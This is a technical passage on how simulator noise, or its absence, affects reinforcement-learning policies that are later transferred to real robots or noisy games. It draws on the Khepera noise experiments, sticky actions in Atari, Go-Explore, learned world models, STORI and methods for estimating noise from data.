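Roboticists tested these ideas well before deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, compared different amounts of simulated noise on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of how the real robot's sensors and wheels behaved. They then evolved small neural networks to control the robot, using a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the higher-scoring existing ones. Like reinforcement learning, this method selects policies by their simulated score, though it is not reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

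One task was to cover as much of a cluttered arena as possible without hitting anything, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task, Jakobi and colleagues ran the evolution five times with no noise, five times with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and five times with twice that amount. The noise affected both the sensors (observation noise) and the motors (action noise). They then loaded the evolved networks into the real robot and scored each one out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. They separately rated how good and how robust the behaviour was in simulation.

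| Task | Simulated noise | Match with reality, average | Match with reality, range | Quality in simulation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 6.2 | 4 to 8 | 4.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Measured | 8.0 | 7 to 9 | 6.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Doubled | 6.8 | 5 to 8 | 4.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 5.6 | 4 to 8 | 6.4 |
| Light seeking | Measured | 7.8 | 6 to 10 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Doubled | 5.4 | 2 to 7 | 5.8 |

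The measured noise level has the best average in every column, but each average covers only five runs. If noise made no difference, randomly shuffling the ten marks for "none" and "measured" would produce a lead this large in match about 6% of the time for obstacle avoidance and 7% for light seeking. A combined lead this large over both tasks would occur less than 1% of the time, so the pattern is probably not due to chance. The marks are also subjective, since the people who built the simulator awarded them, and the paper mentions no blinding.

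A more serious problem is that the match score does not measure how well the real robot did its job. Jakobi and colleagues report that networks from the noise-free simulator generally moved more noisily on the real robot, and that networks from the doubled-noise simulator moved less noisily. Some of the lost marks therefore reflect how smooth the simulation looked, and the same network might have scored better if replayed in a simulator with the right amount of noise. The averages are fairly weak evidence that missing noise produces worse robots, but two individual cases show the effect much more clearly.

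In the noise-free simulator, one obstacle avoider learned to turn through exactly ninety degrees every time, which kept it going round the room indefinitely with a good score. The network was blind on one side, but this didn't matter as long as the robot stayed on its circuit. The real robot never turned through exactly ninety degrees, so it couldn't settle into the circuit and ended up hitting things on its blind side. Random turning errors accumulate, so if each turn were off by 2 degrees, the heading would typically be off by 10 degrees after 25 turns. Starting each simulated trial from a random position and orientation did not prevent the exploit.

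The other case is a light seeker that evolved with doubled noise and came to depend on it. It had a light sensor on each side, which drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received barely enough light to register, too little to drive both wheels at once. In the simulator, the excess noise occasionally pushed both readings up together, and the robot moved forward. On the real robot the readings were steadier, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. This network scored 7 for quality in simulation and 2 for match with reality, the lowest match of all thirty networks. Excess noise is evidently another regularity that training can exploit.

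Luck also affected the scores in these experiments, because each network was tested in only two trials of 20 simulated seconds. In the noise-free simulator, having so few trials favoured brittle strategies that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With doubled noise, the same network could score very differently in two identical evaluations. Jakobi and colleagues note that more trials would have made the scores more reliable but the runs longer, and a run already took between 40 minutes and an hour on a workstation of the time. More trials would also have left the ninety-degree robot's simulated turns just as exact.

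Jakobi and colleagues had also conjectured that adding more noise than they had measured would help by masking the simulator's other errors. They found only inconclusive support for this. Their simulator used a single simple noise distribution and ignored differences between individual sensors, yet controllers developed in it at the measured noise level transferred well.

### The Brute

The Atari emulator that later became a standard test bed for reinforcement learning is deterministic because it faithfully reproduces the original console, which had no source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how game programmers worked around this. A game could generate pseudo-random numbers, but the cartridge fixed the seed, so programmers advanced the generator once per frame, including on the title screen. The numbers then depended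 on how long the player took to press start. Other games used the player's actions as the source of randomness. Both methods relied on an unpredictable human player, so they produce no variation when a program starts on the same frame and sends the same actions each time.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes an algorithm called the Brute, which shows how far an agent can get by exploiting determinism alone. The Brute stores everything it has tried in a tree whose nodes are complete histories of actions and observations since the game began. At the end of an episode, it works back from the last step to the first and updates the best total score it knows how to reach from each node. It treats untried actions as infinitely bad. In the next episode, it repeats the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better. It does this less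 often at nodes it has visited many times.

The Brute never generalises from one screen to a similar one. Even so, an early version outscored the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games, though under a different evaluation protocol.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* introduced sticky actions to make this kind of memorisation fail. At each frame, the emulator executes the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previously executed action with probability 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the delay lasts exactly k frames with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75 (the paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped). The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second, which hardly affects a player who is watching the screen. But a memorised sequence with twenty changes of action runs exactly as planned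 with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

The table gives average scores after 50 million frames, without noise and with sticky actions. SARSA here uses hand-designed visual features, and DQN (deep Q-network) is a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | SARSA, no noise | SARSA, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
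| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scores highest in Asterix and Space Invaders but does very badly in Freeway, so determinism doesn't guarantee that a memoriser will find a good sequence of actions. With sticky actions, it comes last in all five games and keeps only 4% of its score in Asterix. DQN loses 11% in Asterix and barely changes in the other games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* concludes that the Brute was the only algorithm substantially affected. This slightly understates the effect on SARSA, which lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, more than the variation between its 24 trials can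 easily explain. SARSA may have relied partly on determinism, or sticky actions may have made those games harder to control, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

The agents in the "sticky" columns trained with sticky actions from the start, so the table measures how much each learning algorithm relies on determinism. It doesn't show how a policy trained without noise would perform once noise was added, which is the situation of a robot leaving a deterministic simulator. DQN's small losses are no evidence that a DQN policy trained on the noise-free game would still perform well with sticky actions.

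### Evolved agents that met noise later

Hausknecht and Stone did test trained agents under noise that was absent from training. One agent, which they call memorizing-NEAT, had evolved on deterministic games. The other, randomized-NEAT, had evolved on the same games while a random action replaced its choice on 0.5% of frames. The NEAT algorithm evolves both the connections and the weights of a neural network. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* says these agents came from HyperNEAT, a variant for larger networks. Hausknecht and Stone ran both agents on 61 games under different kinds and amounts of noise.

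Without noise, the memorising agent scored higher than the agent that had evolved with noise. Its performance fell drastically once random actions made up as little as 0.5% of the total, or roughly one every three seconds at 60 frames a second. Randomly repeating the previous action hurt it just as much but had very little effect on the other agent. Training with noise thus made the agent more tolerant of noise but lowered its score in the deterministic game. The size of that loss is hard to judge because the results appear only as box plots of standardised scores, each from a single evaluation of the 61 games.

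An earlier experiment by the same group was designed to detect memorisation directly. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved some agents that saw the game screen and others that saw only random noise, generated from a fixed seed so that it was the same in every episode. An agent that sees only noise can't react to the game. It can improve only by learning which action to take for each noise image, which amounts to memorising the game. Its score is therefore a baseline that an agent that sees the screen should beat before anyone credits it with playing the game.

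### Why random starts are not enough

The simplest remedy is to vary where the game starts, with a random number of "do nothing" actions or with starting points taken from human play. This exposes an agent that has memorised one sequence from one starting point. When Hausknecht and Stone tried between 0 and 499 "do nothing" actions, the memorising agent's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero anyway. The score changed in Freeway, so the claim in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that these actions have no effect there can't hold for every delay.

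Random starts don't stop an agent from memorising if it also trains with them. An agent that trains on 30 different starts can learn 30 sequences of actions and recognise from the first screens which one it needs. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that methods like the Brute still perform well under either kind of random start. Hausknecht and Stone found that the random delays hurt the noise-trained agent quite badly, which suggests that the delays test more than memorisation. Human starting points also make scores hard to compare, since a start late in a game of Pong leaves fewer points to win.

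Noise throughout the episode avoids these problems, but its form matters. Uniform action noise replaces the agent's choice with a random legal action. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and one wrong hop at the edge costs a life. Under uniform noise, that hop can occur whenever the player is near the edge, whatever the agent chooses. Sticky actions only repeat actions the agent has already chosen, so it can prepare by switching to "do nothing" before it lands. If it switches four frames ahead, the old action persists for all four with a probability of only 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. The agent could not prepare this way under a random delay of fixed length, because the old action would continue until the delay ran out, even after the agent had chosen another.

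The other candidates have more technical drawbacks. If each action lasts for a random number of frames, the agent cannot respond until the action ends, yet it has perfect reaction time when a new one begins. If the game and the agent run asynchronously, communication delays supply the noise, but results then depend on the hardware, and the game becomes deterministic again on a fast enough machine. Hausknecht and Stone suggest that two-player games may be the best long-run solution, since the opponent would provide the unpredictability.

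Sticky actions were a deliberate compromise, which limits what a good score under them shows. One of the stated design criteria was that existing games should not become harder for algorithms that don't rely on determinism. That is sensible for a test of memorisation, but it favours noise that leaves the best policy roughly unchanged, whereas the slips beside the cliff matter because they change which policy is best. An agent that copes with sticky actions has shown that it reacts to the screen, but not that it would keep away from an edge on a slippery floor.

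### Go-Explore and current practice

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposed sticky actions for training as well as testing. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues described in 2019, led to a dispute over that proposal. The algorithm is designed for games in which rewards are so rare that random exploration seldom finds any. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, restores the emulator to the exact state of one of them and explores at random from there, so it never has to find its own way back. This produces a sequence of actions that scores well in the deterministic game. A second phase trains a neural network to reproduce that success with noise added to the game. On Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game to explore, the final policies averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

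Critics objected that no real robot can restore a saved state, and that the comparison was unfair because the other algorithms had to learn without doing so. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that the final policy has to cope with noise but the search for it need not, and that a simulator's determinism is worth exploiting when available. This is reasonable for someone who trains in simulation and deploys elsewhere, provided that the second phase contains noise like that of the real system. The noise-free search may still settle on a route that works badly under noise, which the policy then has to unlearn in the second phase. In 2021 the same group published a version that learns to travel back to a saved state instead of restoring it, and so can train with noise throughout.

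Sticky actions, with a repeat probability of 0.25, have been the default in the Arcade Learning Environment's "v5" games since 2021, but the older "v4" games, which have none, are still available. Two recent scores reported under the same Atari game's name may therefore come from different transition kernels. Hafner and colleagues used sticky actions for the 57-game results of their DreamerV3 agent, published in *Nature* in 2025. STORI, a benchmark from the same year, adds other kinds of randomness to the games.

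## Learned simulators that predict too little variance

The Atari emulator is deterministic because the console was. A world model is a simulator learned from data, usually a neural network that predicts what comes next from the current state and an action. It can end up nearly deterministic even when the data are very noisy, because a very common way of training such networks removes the noise without anyone choosing to.

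### How a network averages the noise away

Suppose a ball hits a post and lands one metre to the left (−1) or one metre to the right (+1), with equal probability. A network has a single output, μ, for the landing place y. Training adjusts μ to minimise the squared error, averaged over the recorded bounces, and that average splits into two parts:

E[(y − μ)²] = (μ − m)² + v

Here m is the mean of the landing places and v is their variance. The network can't change v, so the loss is lowest at μ = m. For the ball, m = 0 and v = 1. Predicting 0 gives a squared error of 1 on every bounce, whereas predicting +1 gives 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. The network therefore predicts 0, even though the ball never lands there. Training on more bounces would only bring the prediction closer to 0.

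To simulate more than one step, the model takes its own prediction as the next input. After the bounce, that input is a ball at 0, a state that appears nowhere in the data, so the data don't determine what the network predicts next. The rollout (the simulated run) is also deterministic. If the ball hits ten such posts in a row, the real runs spread out with a standard deviation of about 3.2 metres, while every simulated run follows the same path down the middle. Training then optimises the policy against that one smooth run, and the policy can exploit its regularity, as it does in a hand-written deterministic simulator.

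Rare events affect the average even less, so an occasional slip towards a cliff becomes the slight drift that misled the planner earlier. A network trained to minimise absolute error instead of squared error predicts the median, which omits the slip completely.

### Predicting a spread

The usual remedy is a second output, σ, so that the network describes a bell curve instead of a point. Training then minimises

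ln σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

The first term penalises a wide curve, and the second penalises errors more heavily when the curve is narrow. If the average squared error is e, the derivative with respect to σ is 1/σ − e/σ³, which is zero when σ² = e. For the ball this gives μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the mean and variance are right. The shape is still wrong, because 38% of draws fall within half a metre of the middle.

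Whether that matters depends on what the robot can do. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for catching the ball and can reach half a metre to either side. It can take up a position before the bounce, or wait to see where the ball goes, which guarantees a catch but reduces the reward by 0.2.

| Policy | Simulator that predicts the mean | Simulator with a bell curve | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
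| Stand at +1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then move | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the simulator that predicts the mean, standing in the middle scores best, although it is the worst policy in reality. In the one that predicts a bell curve, waiting scores best, as it does in reality. But if the robot has no time to wait, it still goes to the middle and catches nothing, even though the simulator's variance is exactly right. A mixture of two bell curves, one around each landing place, would solve this.

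Even a network with a σ output can fail to learn the noise. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines the released code of RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot. The code draws a sample μ + σz, where z is a standard normal random number, and takes the squared error of that sample. Averaged over z, this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the data are. On synthetic data with known noise, the loss made the predicted noise 22 times too small, whereas the likelihood loss above came within about 2% of the true level. RWM-U's developers had taken the small σ as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness, but this loss pushes σ towards zero in any environment. The problem may not be widespread. Of the 13 public repositories that Singh inspected, ten have the same kind of σ output, and only one of them offers this loss, as an option.

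### Noise in the world and uncertainty about the model

The spread σ represents transition noise, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. The network's parameters are also uncertain, since a different sample of bounces would have produced a slightly different network. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it, as it would for an unmeasured slip rate. A common way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of several networks with different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ.

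In a probabilistic ensemble, each member k outputs both a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. The variance of the combined prediction is then

total variance = average of σₖ² + variance of the μₖ across members

After a million bounces off the same post, every member gives a mean near 0 and a spread near 1, so the first term is about 1 and the second is almost 0. For a post with an unfamiliar shape, three members might give means of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, and the second term would be 0.38. Recording bounces off the new post would shrink only the second term.

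An ensemble of networks that predict only the mean lacks the first term, because its members don't predict a variance. They all predict that the ball will be at 0, so they hardly disagree, even though the outcome is as random as a coin toss. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the outcome is predictable.

The simulator should draw new outcome noise at every step, but it should pick an ensemble member at the start of the episode and keep it, because each member is a guess at one fixed kernel. RWM-U also penalizes the reward when the members disagree, which steers the policy away from situations where the model is unreliable. The penalty doesn't protect against dangers that are well represented in the data. If the data contain thousands of slips beside the cliff, the members predict nearly the same slip rate and the penalty there is close to zero, so the simulated transitions themselves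 have to include the falls.

Singh compared the disagreement among RWM-U's five ensemble members with the model's actual errors. The disagreement ranks the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it is much too small. If the predicted normal distribution had the right width, 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation. With the released model, 16% do after one step and only 4.6% over 100 steps. One reason is that the members share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Another is that the released code feeds every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step, so the ensemble as a whole also does mean prediction. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the 100-step figure rose to 33%.

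Multiplying the spread by a separate factor for each horizon brought the share of the released model's errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. Large errors remained too common, with 84% of errors over 100 steps falling within two standard deviations instead of 95%. The method also worked inconsistently on recordings that a model had not trained on. These results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policies, so the effect of the undersized spread on a real robot is unknown.

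### The temperature experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported an early and influential test of training a policy entirely inside a learned simulator. The task was Take Cover, from VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

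Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each screen into 64 numbers. A second network, which keeps a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. It outputs a mixture of bell curves because a monster either fires or doesn't, and the average of the two is a screen that never occurs. They then used this learned game to evolve a controller with only 1,088 parameters.

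The temperature, τ, controls how random the learned game is. Usually, the program raises the probability of each curve in the mixture to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and multiplies each curve's variance by τ. At τ = 1, it samples from the distribution as learned. Suppose the curve for "the monster fires" has a probability of 10%. At τ = 0.5 this falls to 1.2%, and at τ = 0.1 to about three in ten billion. At τ = 1.3 it rises to about 16%.

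| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At τ = 0.1, the monsters in the learned game never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy survives to the end, so training has no basis for preferring one over another. In the real game, the trained agent lasts about as long as one that moves at random (193 versus 210). Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as worse than random, but if the ± figures are standard deviations over the 100 test games, the difference could easily be chance.

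The agent trained at τ = 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the learned one. The later version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), attributes this to the learned game being noisier and harder. A small reality gap is again a poor sign of a good policy. The agent trained at τ = 1.30 has the smallest gap in the table, with only 21 between its two scores, but it survives 339 fewer steps in the real game than the agent trained at 1.15.

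Finding the best temperature required testing all five agents in the real game. Its lead may be partly luck, since the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Tuning τ this way also requires access to the real system, which learned simulators are often meant to make unnecessary.

### Missing randomness or a wrong model

The learned game had another flaw, which is unrelated to low temperature and can occur even in a model with the right amount of noise. In early experiments the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some runs, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller could read the model's internal memory and steer the model into situations unlike any in the recordings, where its predictions were wrong.

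Raising the temperature affects both problems, because it brings the fireballs back and makes an exactly timed trick less dependable. Going from τ = 0.1 to τ = 1 restores randomness that the network had learned but the sampling had suppressed, and the real score rises from 193 to 868. Above 1, the game is noisier than the network's own estimate. If that estimate were accurate, the extra noise should not have helped, so the further rise to 1,092 suggests that it masked errors in the model, much as Jakobi and colleagues had conjectured for their robots. The network may also have underestimated the noise, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

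Distinguishing model error from missing randomness would require changing one thing at a time. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) does this for model error. Its tests keep the vehicle's physical dynamics and the learned model fixed but give the model wrong values for mass and thrust. One type of model then loses most of its successes, whether the values are too high or too low. No randomness was missing, so the remedy here is better measurements or a model that tolerates bad ones.

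### STORI and the bank robber

In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) tested world models on Atari games with added randomness, which they sort into five types. The table shows how they applied each type to BankHeist, a game in which the player drives through a maze-like city robbing banks. It also shows the returns of DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a world model and train inside it.

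| Type | What it covers | In BankHeist | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise in the agent's actions | A random action replaces the chosen one 30% of the time | 198 ± 21 | 128 ± 31 |
| 2.1 | Random events independent of the action | The robber jumps to another city with probability 0.001 | 664 ± 588 | 468 ± 508 |
| 2.2 | Rules that change over time | The game alternates between types 3.1 and 3.2 every 600 steps | 683 ± 477 | 268 ± 296 |
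| 3.1 | A state the agent has to infer from the screen | The ordinary game | 562 ± 321 | 1,016 ± 148 |
| 3.2 | Missing information | City blocks are invisible in 75% of frames | 850 ± 514 | 43 ± 23 |

Only types 1 and 2.1 are transition noise in the sense used here, and types 3.1 and 3.2 concern what the agent can observe. *STORI* calls its formula for type 1 "sticky actions", but the formula and the code both substitute a random action. This is the uniform action noise that *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* rejected. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps on each version of four games, with three random seeds, and then played 100 test episodes.

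Barsainyan and colleagues tested whether the world models had learned the jumps between cities by repeating a single action for 1,000 steps, once in the ordinary game and once in the game with jumps. The jumps raised the variance of the game's states by 299 in the DreamerV3 test and by 324 in the STORM test, but the variance the models predicted rose by only 0.005 and 0.012, respectively.

*STORI* concludes that the models underestimate the variance "by 300×", but 300 is a difference between two variances, not a ratio, and it depends on the units of the state. Dividing the actual increase by the predicted one would give a factor in the tens of thousands. That would also be misleading, because the description doesn't make clear whether the predicted variance is for the next step or the whole run. Suppose a value has a 0.001 chance of jumping at each step, and a single jump halfway through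 the run changes it permanently from 0 to 20. Its variance over the run is 100, but just before the jump a perfect model would predict a next-step variance of only 0.001 × 0.999 × 20², or 0.4. On the same assumptions, a perfect model's next-step variance would have risen by a little over 1 in the *STORI* test. The two models would still be too confident by a factor of 100 or more, so the finding probably holds, though in a much weaker form than the headline number suggests.

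The variance test is weak evidence of how well the policies play. Both models missed the jumps, yet DreamerV3's average return was higher with jumps than without (664 against 562), while STORM's fell by more than half. With three seeds and standard deviations of over 500, neither change is firmly established. The agent can't cause or prevent jumps, so the best action in most situations may be the same with or without them, as with additive noise in linear-quadratic control. Barsainyan and colleagues also found that DreamerV3 tended to stay near the city gates, cross between cities and rob the nearest banks, which avoided much of the added difficulty.

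Lower returns would not prove that the world model was at fault either. In Breakout, when one in four block hits stopped counting, DreamerV3's return fell from 61 to 14 and STORM's from 24 to 16. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the game is harder. *STORI* doesn't compare these agents with one that plans using the true probabilities, which would be needed to separate the unavoidable loss from any caused by a bad model. As in the sticky-action comparison, both agents also trained with the noise they faced in testing.

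### Checking predictions against known probabilities

A better test of predicted noise uses a game whose exact probabilities are known. In *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) built a small version of Pac-Man on an 8-by-8 grid with three ghosts that move at random. They compared several kinds of world model on validity, which is the share of 64-step rollouts that never break the game's rules, and on the total-variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the ghosts' positions.

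A different way of running the model scores best on each measure. Validity was highest with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely option for each patch of the screen. After a fifth of the full training budget, about 86% of one greedy model's rollouts stayed valid to the end. But greedy decoding makes the same prediction every time, so the ghosts become predictable. If the ghosts had 16 equally likely arrangements, a greedy model would always output the same one, and its distance from the truth would be 15/16, or about 0.94. A policy trained against it could learn to walk through gaps that are open only some of the time in the real game.

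A model that draws each patch at random from its predicted distribution matched the true probabilities best, with a distance of 0.30. Each estimate rests on only 32 predictions, so with 16 equally likely arrangements, even a perfect model would score about 0.26 on average from sampling error alone. Another model that samples at random scored 0.67, although it produced more valid rollouts than some better-calibrated models. Parisot and colleagues trained no policies, but their results show that a simulator can obey every rule of a game and still get the probabilities badly wrong.

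A learned simulator can also be too noisy. *MitoWorld* (2026) predicts how single cells develop after genetic changes, and compares several ways of adding noise to the same average prediction. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes three hours ahead contained 98.0% with equal noise in every direction and 97.9% with freely fitted noise, so both were too wide. *MitoWorld* instead ties the amount of noise to how much information about the cell's starting state has been lost, which gave 89.7% with a range about a third narrower. The work does not involve a policy, but it shows that fitting the noise level does not necessarily make it right.

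Average prediction error would miss most of these problems. *CASSANDRA* (2026) reports that several models of a simulated coffee shop predicted equally well on average. It cautions that this accuracy is not enough for good planning, because a model can achieve it without capturing which variables affect which.

### Using recorded noise instead of learning it

Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, give the world model a random number as an extra input, so that the same state and action can lead to different next states. Their agent uses the model to calculate how a small change in an action would alter the return. Debes and Tuytelaars argue that earlier methods, which treat this effect as a single number, struggle when it is random. Their agent therefore learns the effect's whole distribution.

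*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) avoids learning the noise distribution where possible. It writes the next state as f(s, a, u), where u is everything random, such as which way a ball bounces. An ordinary world model has to learn how often each u occurs, and Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, its error is at least as large as that of the best possible estimate of those frequencies from the available data. They instead use a counterfactual world model, which starts from a recorded transition and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently while u stayed the same. For example, if the ball went right in the recording, the model only has to predict that a robot standing at +1 would have caught it.

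The frequencies then come from the recordings, and Kim and colleagues report better policies when the effects of actions are easier to predict than the rest of the environment. The method needs either pairs of runs that share the same randomness, which real systems seldom provide, or an ordinary world model that can run backwards to recover u. It also can't supply events missing from the recordings, such as a slip if the robot never slipped during data collection.

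## Modelling slips and disturbances and estimating their size

A designer who adds noise to a simulator by hand must choose its form as well as its size. Designers often pick the form for convenience, usually a random action or a bell curve, but the form can change the best policy as much as the size does.

### Noise models as kernels

Let m(s, a) be the next state in the noise-free simulator. A slip that swaps one legal move for another adds action noise to the transition kernel through K(b | a), the probability that the environment carries out move b when the agent chose a. The three kinds of slip in the table differ only in K. In the other rows, z is a new standard normal draw at every step.

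| Noise model | Next state | Physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slip to a neighbouring direction | K = 1 − p for the chosen move, p/2 for each perpendicular one | Wheels or feet sliding sideways |
| Replacement by a random action | With probability p, a draw from all N actions | Corrupted commands, or no particular cause |
| Push towards a hazard | K = 1 − p for the chosen move, p for the move towards the hazard | A sloping floor, a steady crosswind |
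| Additive Gaussian noise | m(s, a) + σz | Many small, unrelated disturbances |
| Noise that grows with the action | m(s, a + (c + k·abs(a))z) | Motors and muscles |
| Disturbance correlated over time | m(s, a) + d, where the next d is ρd + √(1 − ρ²)σz | Gusts, waves, currents |
| Random delay | m(s, action chosen K steps ago), with K random | Slow networks or processors |

The random-action model produces fewer slips than its nominal rate because some random draws pick the move the agent intended. With four actions, a quarter of the draws do this, so a setting of "1% random actions" produces slips on only 0.75% of steps.

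Models of human movement often include noise that grows with the action. *Predictive simulations of postural control* gives the signal to each simulated muscle a constant noise of up to 3% of the muscle's maximum, plus a part of up to 30% of the signal itself. Without the constant part, an agent could remove all the noise by doing nothing. The proportional part comes from a theory by Harris and Wolpert, and *Optimal Control of Saccades by Spatial-Temporal Activity Patterns*, a study of eye movements, described the experimental evidence for it as limited.

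The kernel is Markov only if the state includes the current disturbance d when disturbances are correlated, and the commands that have not yet arrived when there are delays. Sticky actions are a form of random delay. The average delay can mislead. A robot that moves one square per step and decides to stop with two free squares ahead is safe if the command arrives two steps late but falls if it arrives three steps late, so its risk of falling depends on how often the delay reaches three steps.

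### The direction of a slip

In the cliff example, every slip took the robot over the edge. Suppose instead that the robot slips on 1% of its steps, but not always towards the cliff. The edge route still takes 10 steps, the penalty for a fall is still 100, and the detour still returns −14.

| Where a slip takes the robot | Falls per step | Falls per crossing | Return of the edge | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
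| Always towards the cliff | 1% | 9.6% | −19.1 | Detour |
| To either side, equally often | 0.5% | 4.9% | −14.7 | Detour |
| In any of the three other directions, equally often | 0.33% | 3.3% | −13.1 | Edge |
| Nowhere (the wheels spin) | 0 | 0 | −10 | Edge |

(These returns leave out the time lost to harmless slips, which is about 0.1 per crossing.)

An engineer could therefore measure the slip rate perfectly and still choose the wrong route. If the simulator spreads the 1% over three directions but the real floor slopes towards the cliff, the robot takes the route along the edge and loses 5.1, as it would if the simulator had no noise. With slips in three directions, the total slip rate must reach about 1.3%, instead of 0.43%, before the detour becomes better.

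### Gusts

The timing of slips matters as well. Suppose slips still affect 1% of steps and all push the robot towards the cliff, but they come in gusts. A gust starts about once in 500 steps, lasts five steps and moves the robot one square towards the cliff on each step, regardless of the robot's action.

| Where the robot walks | Falls per crossing, independent pushes | Falls per crossing, gusts |
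|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Two rows further back | 0.0008% | 2.0% |

Along the edge, the first push sends the robot over and the other four make no difference, so bunching the pushes makes falls rarer. The return of the edge route rises from −19.1 to −12.6, which is better than the detour's. In the third row, two rows further back, the robot falls only if it is three squares off course. It can step back after a single push, so independent pushes almost never send it over, but most gusts that hit it do send it over. A simulator with independent pushes would make the edge look too dangerous and the third row look almost completely safe.

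Gusts are also partly predictable. After one push, the chance of another on the next step is 80%, whereas with independent pushes it is still 1%. A robot that detects a gust before stepping onto the edge should wait for it to pass, but an agent trained with independent pushes has no reason to learn to wait.

The correlated Gaussian model has a similar effect. Over a long run, the variance of its summed disturbances is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent with the same σ. With ρ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so a drone that didn't correct its course would typically drift about 4.4 times as far.

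### Estimating noise from residuals

To estimate the noise from recordings, an engineer first fits the mean response, m̂(s, a), and then calculates the residual of each recorded step:

r = s' − m̂(s, a)

The residual contains both the noise and any error in the fitted response. If a car always ends up 2 centimetres wide in sharp turns, the engineer should correct m̂ rather than add 2 centimetres of noise. Residuals are also safer to calculate on recordings not used in the fit, because a flexible model can fit the noise in its training data and make the residuals too small.

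The next step is to group the residuals by state and action. In *Using Data-Driven Domain Randomization to Transfer Robust Control Policies to Mobile Robots*, Sheckells, Garimella and colleagues did this implicitly for a one-fifth-scale car. They recorded about 30 minutes of manual driving and fitted two networks by maximum likelihood, one for the mean response and one for the size and correlation of the noise. The fitted noise in the car's position was larger at high speeds and sharp steering angles, a pattern that a single noise level could not represent.

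Sheckells and colleagues then trained policies to drive round an oval track at up to 6.5 metres per second while avoiding virtual obstacles, and ran each policy for 200 episodes on the real car.

| Simulator used for training | Average distance from the track line | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car model, no noise | 1.8 m | 2.8 m/s |
| Simple car model, hand-tuned noise | 1.4 m | 2.0 m/s |
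| Learned model with learned noise | 1.4 m | 1.8 m/s |

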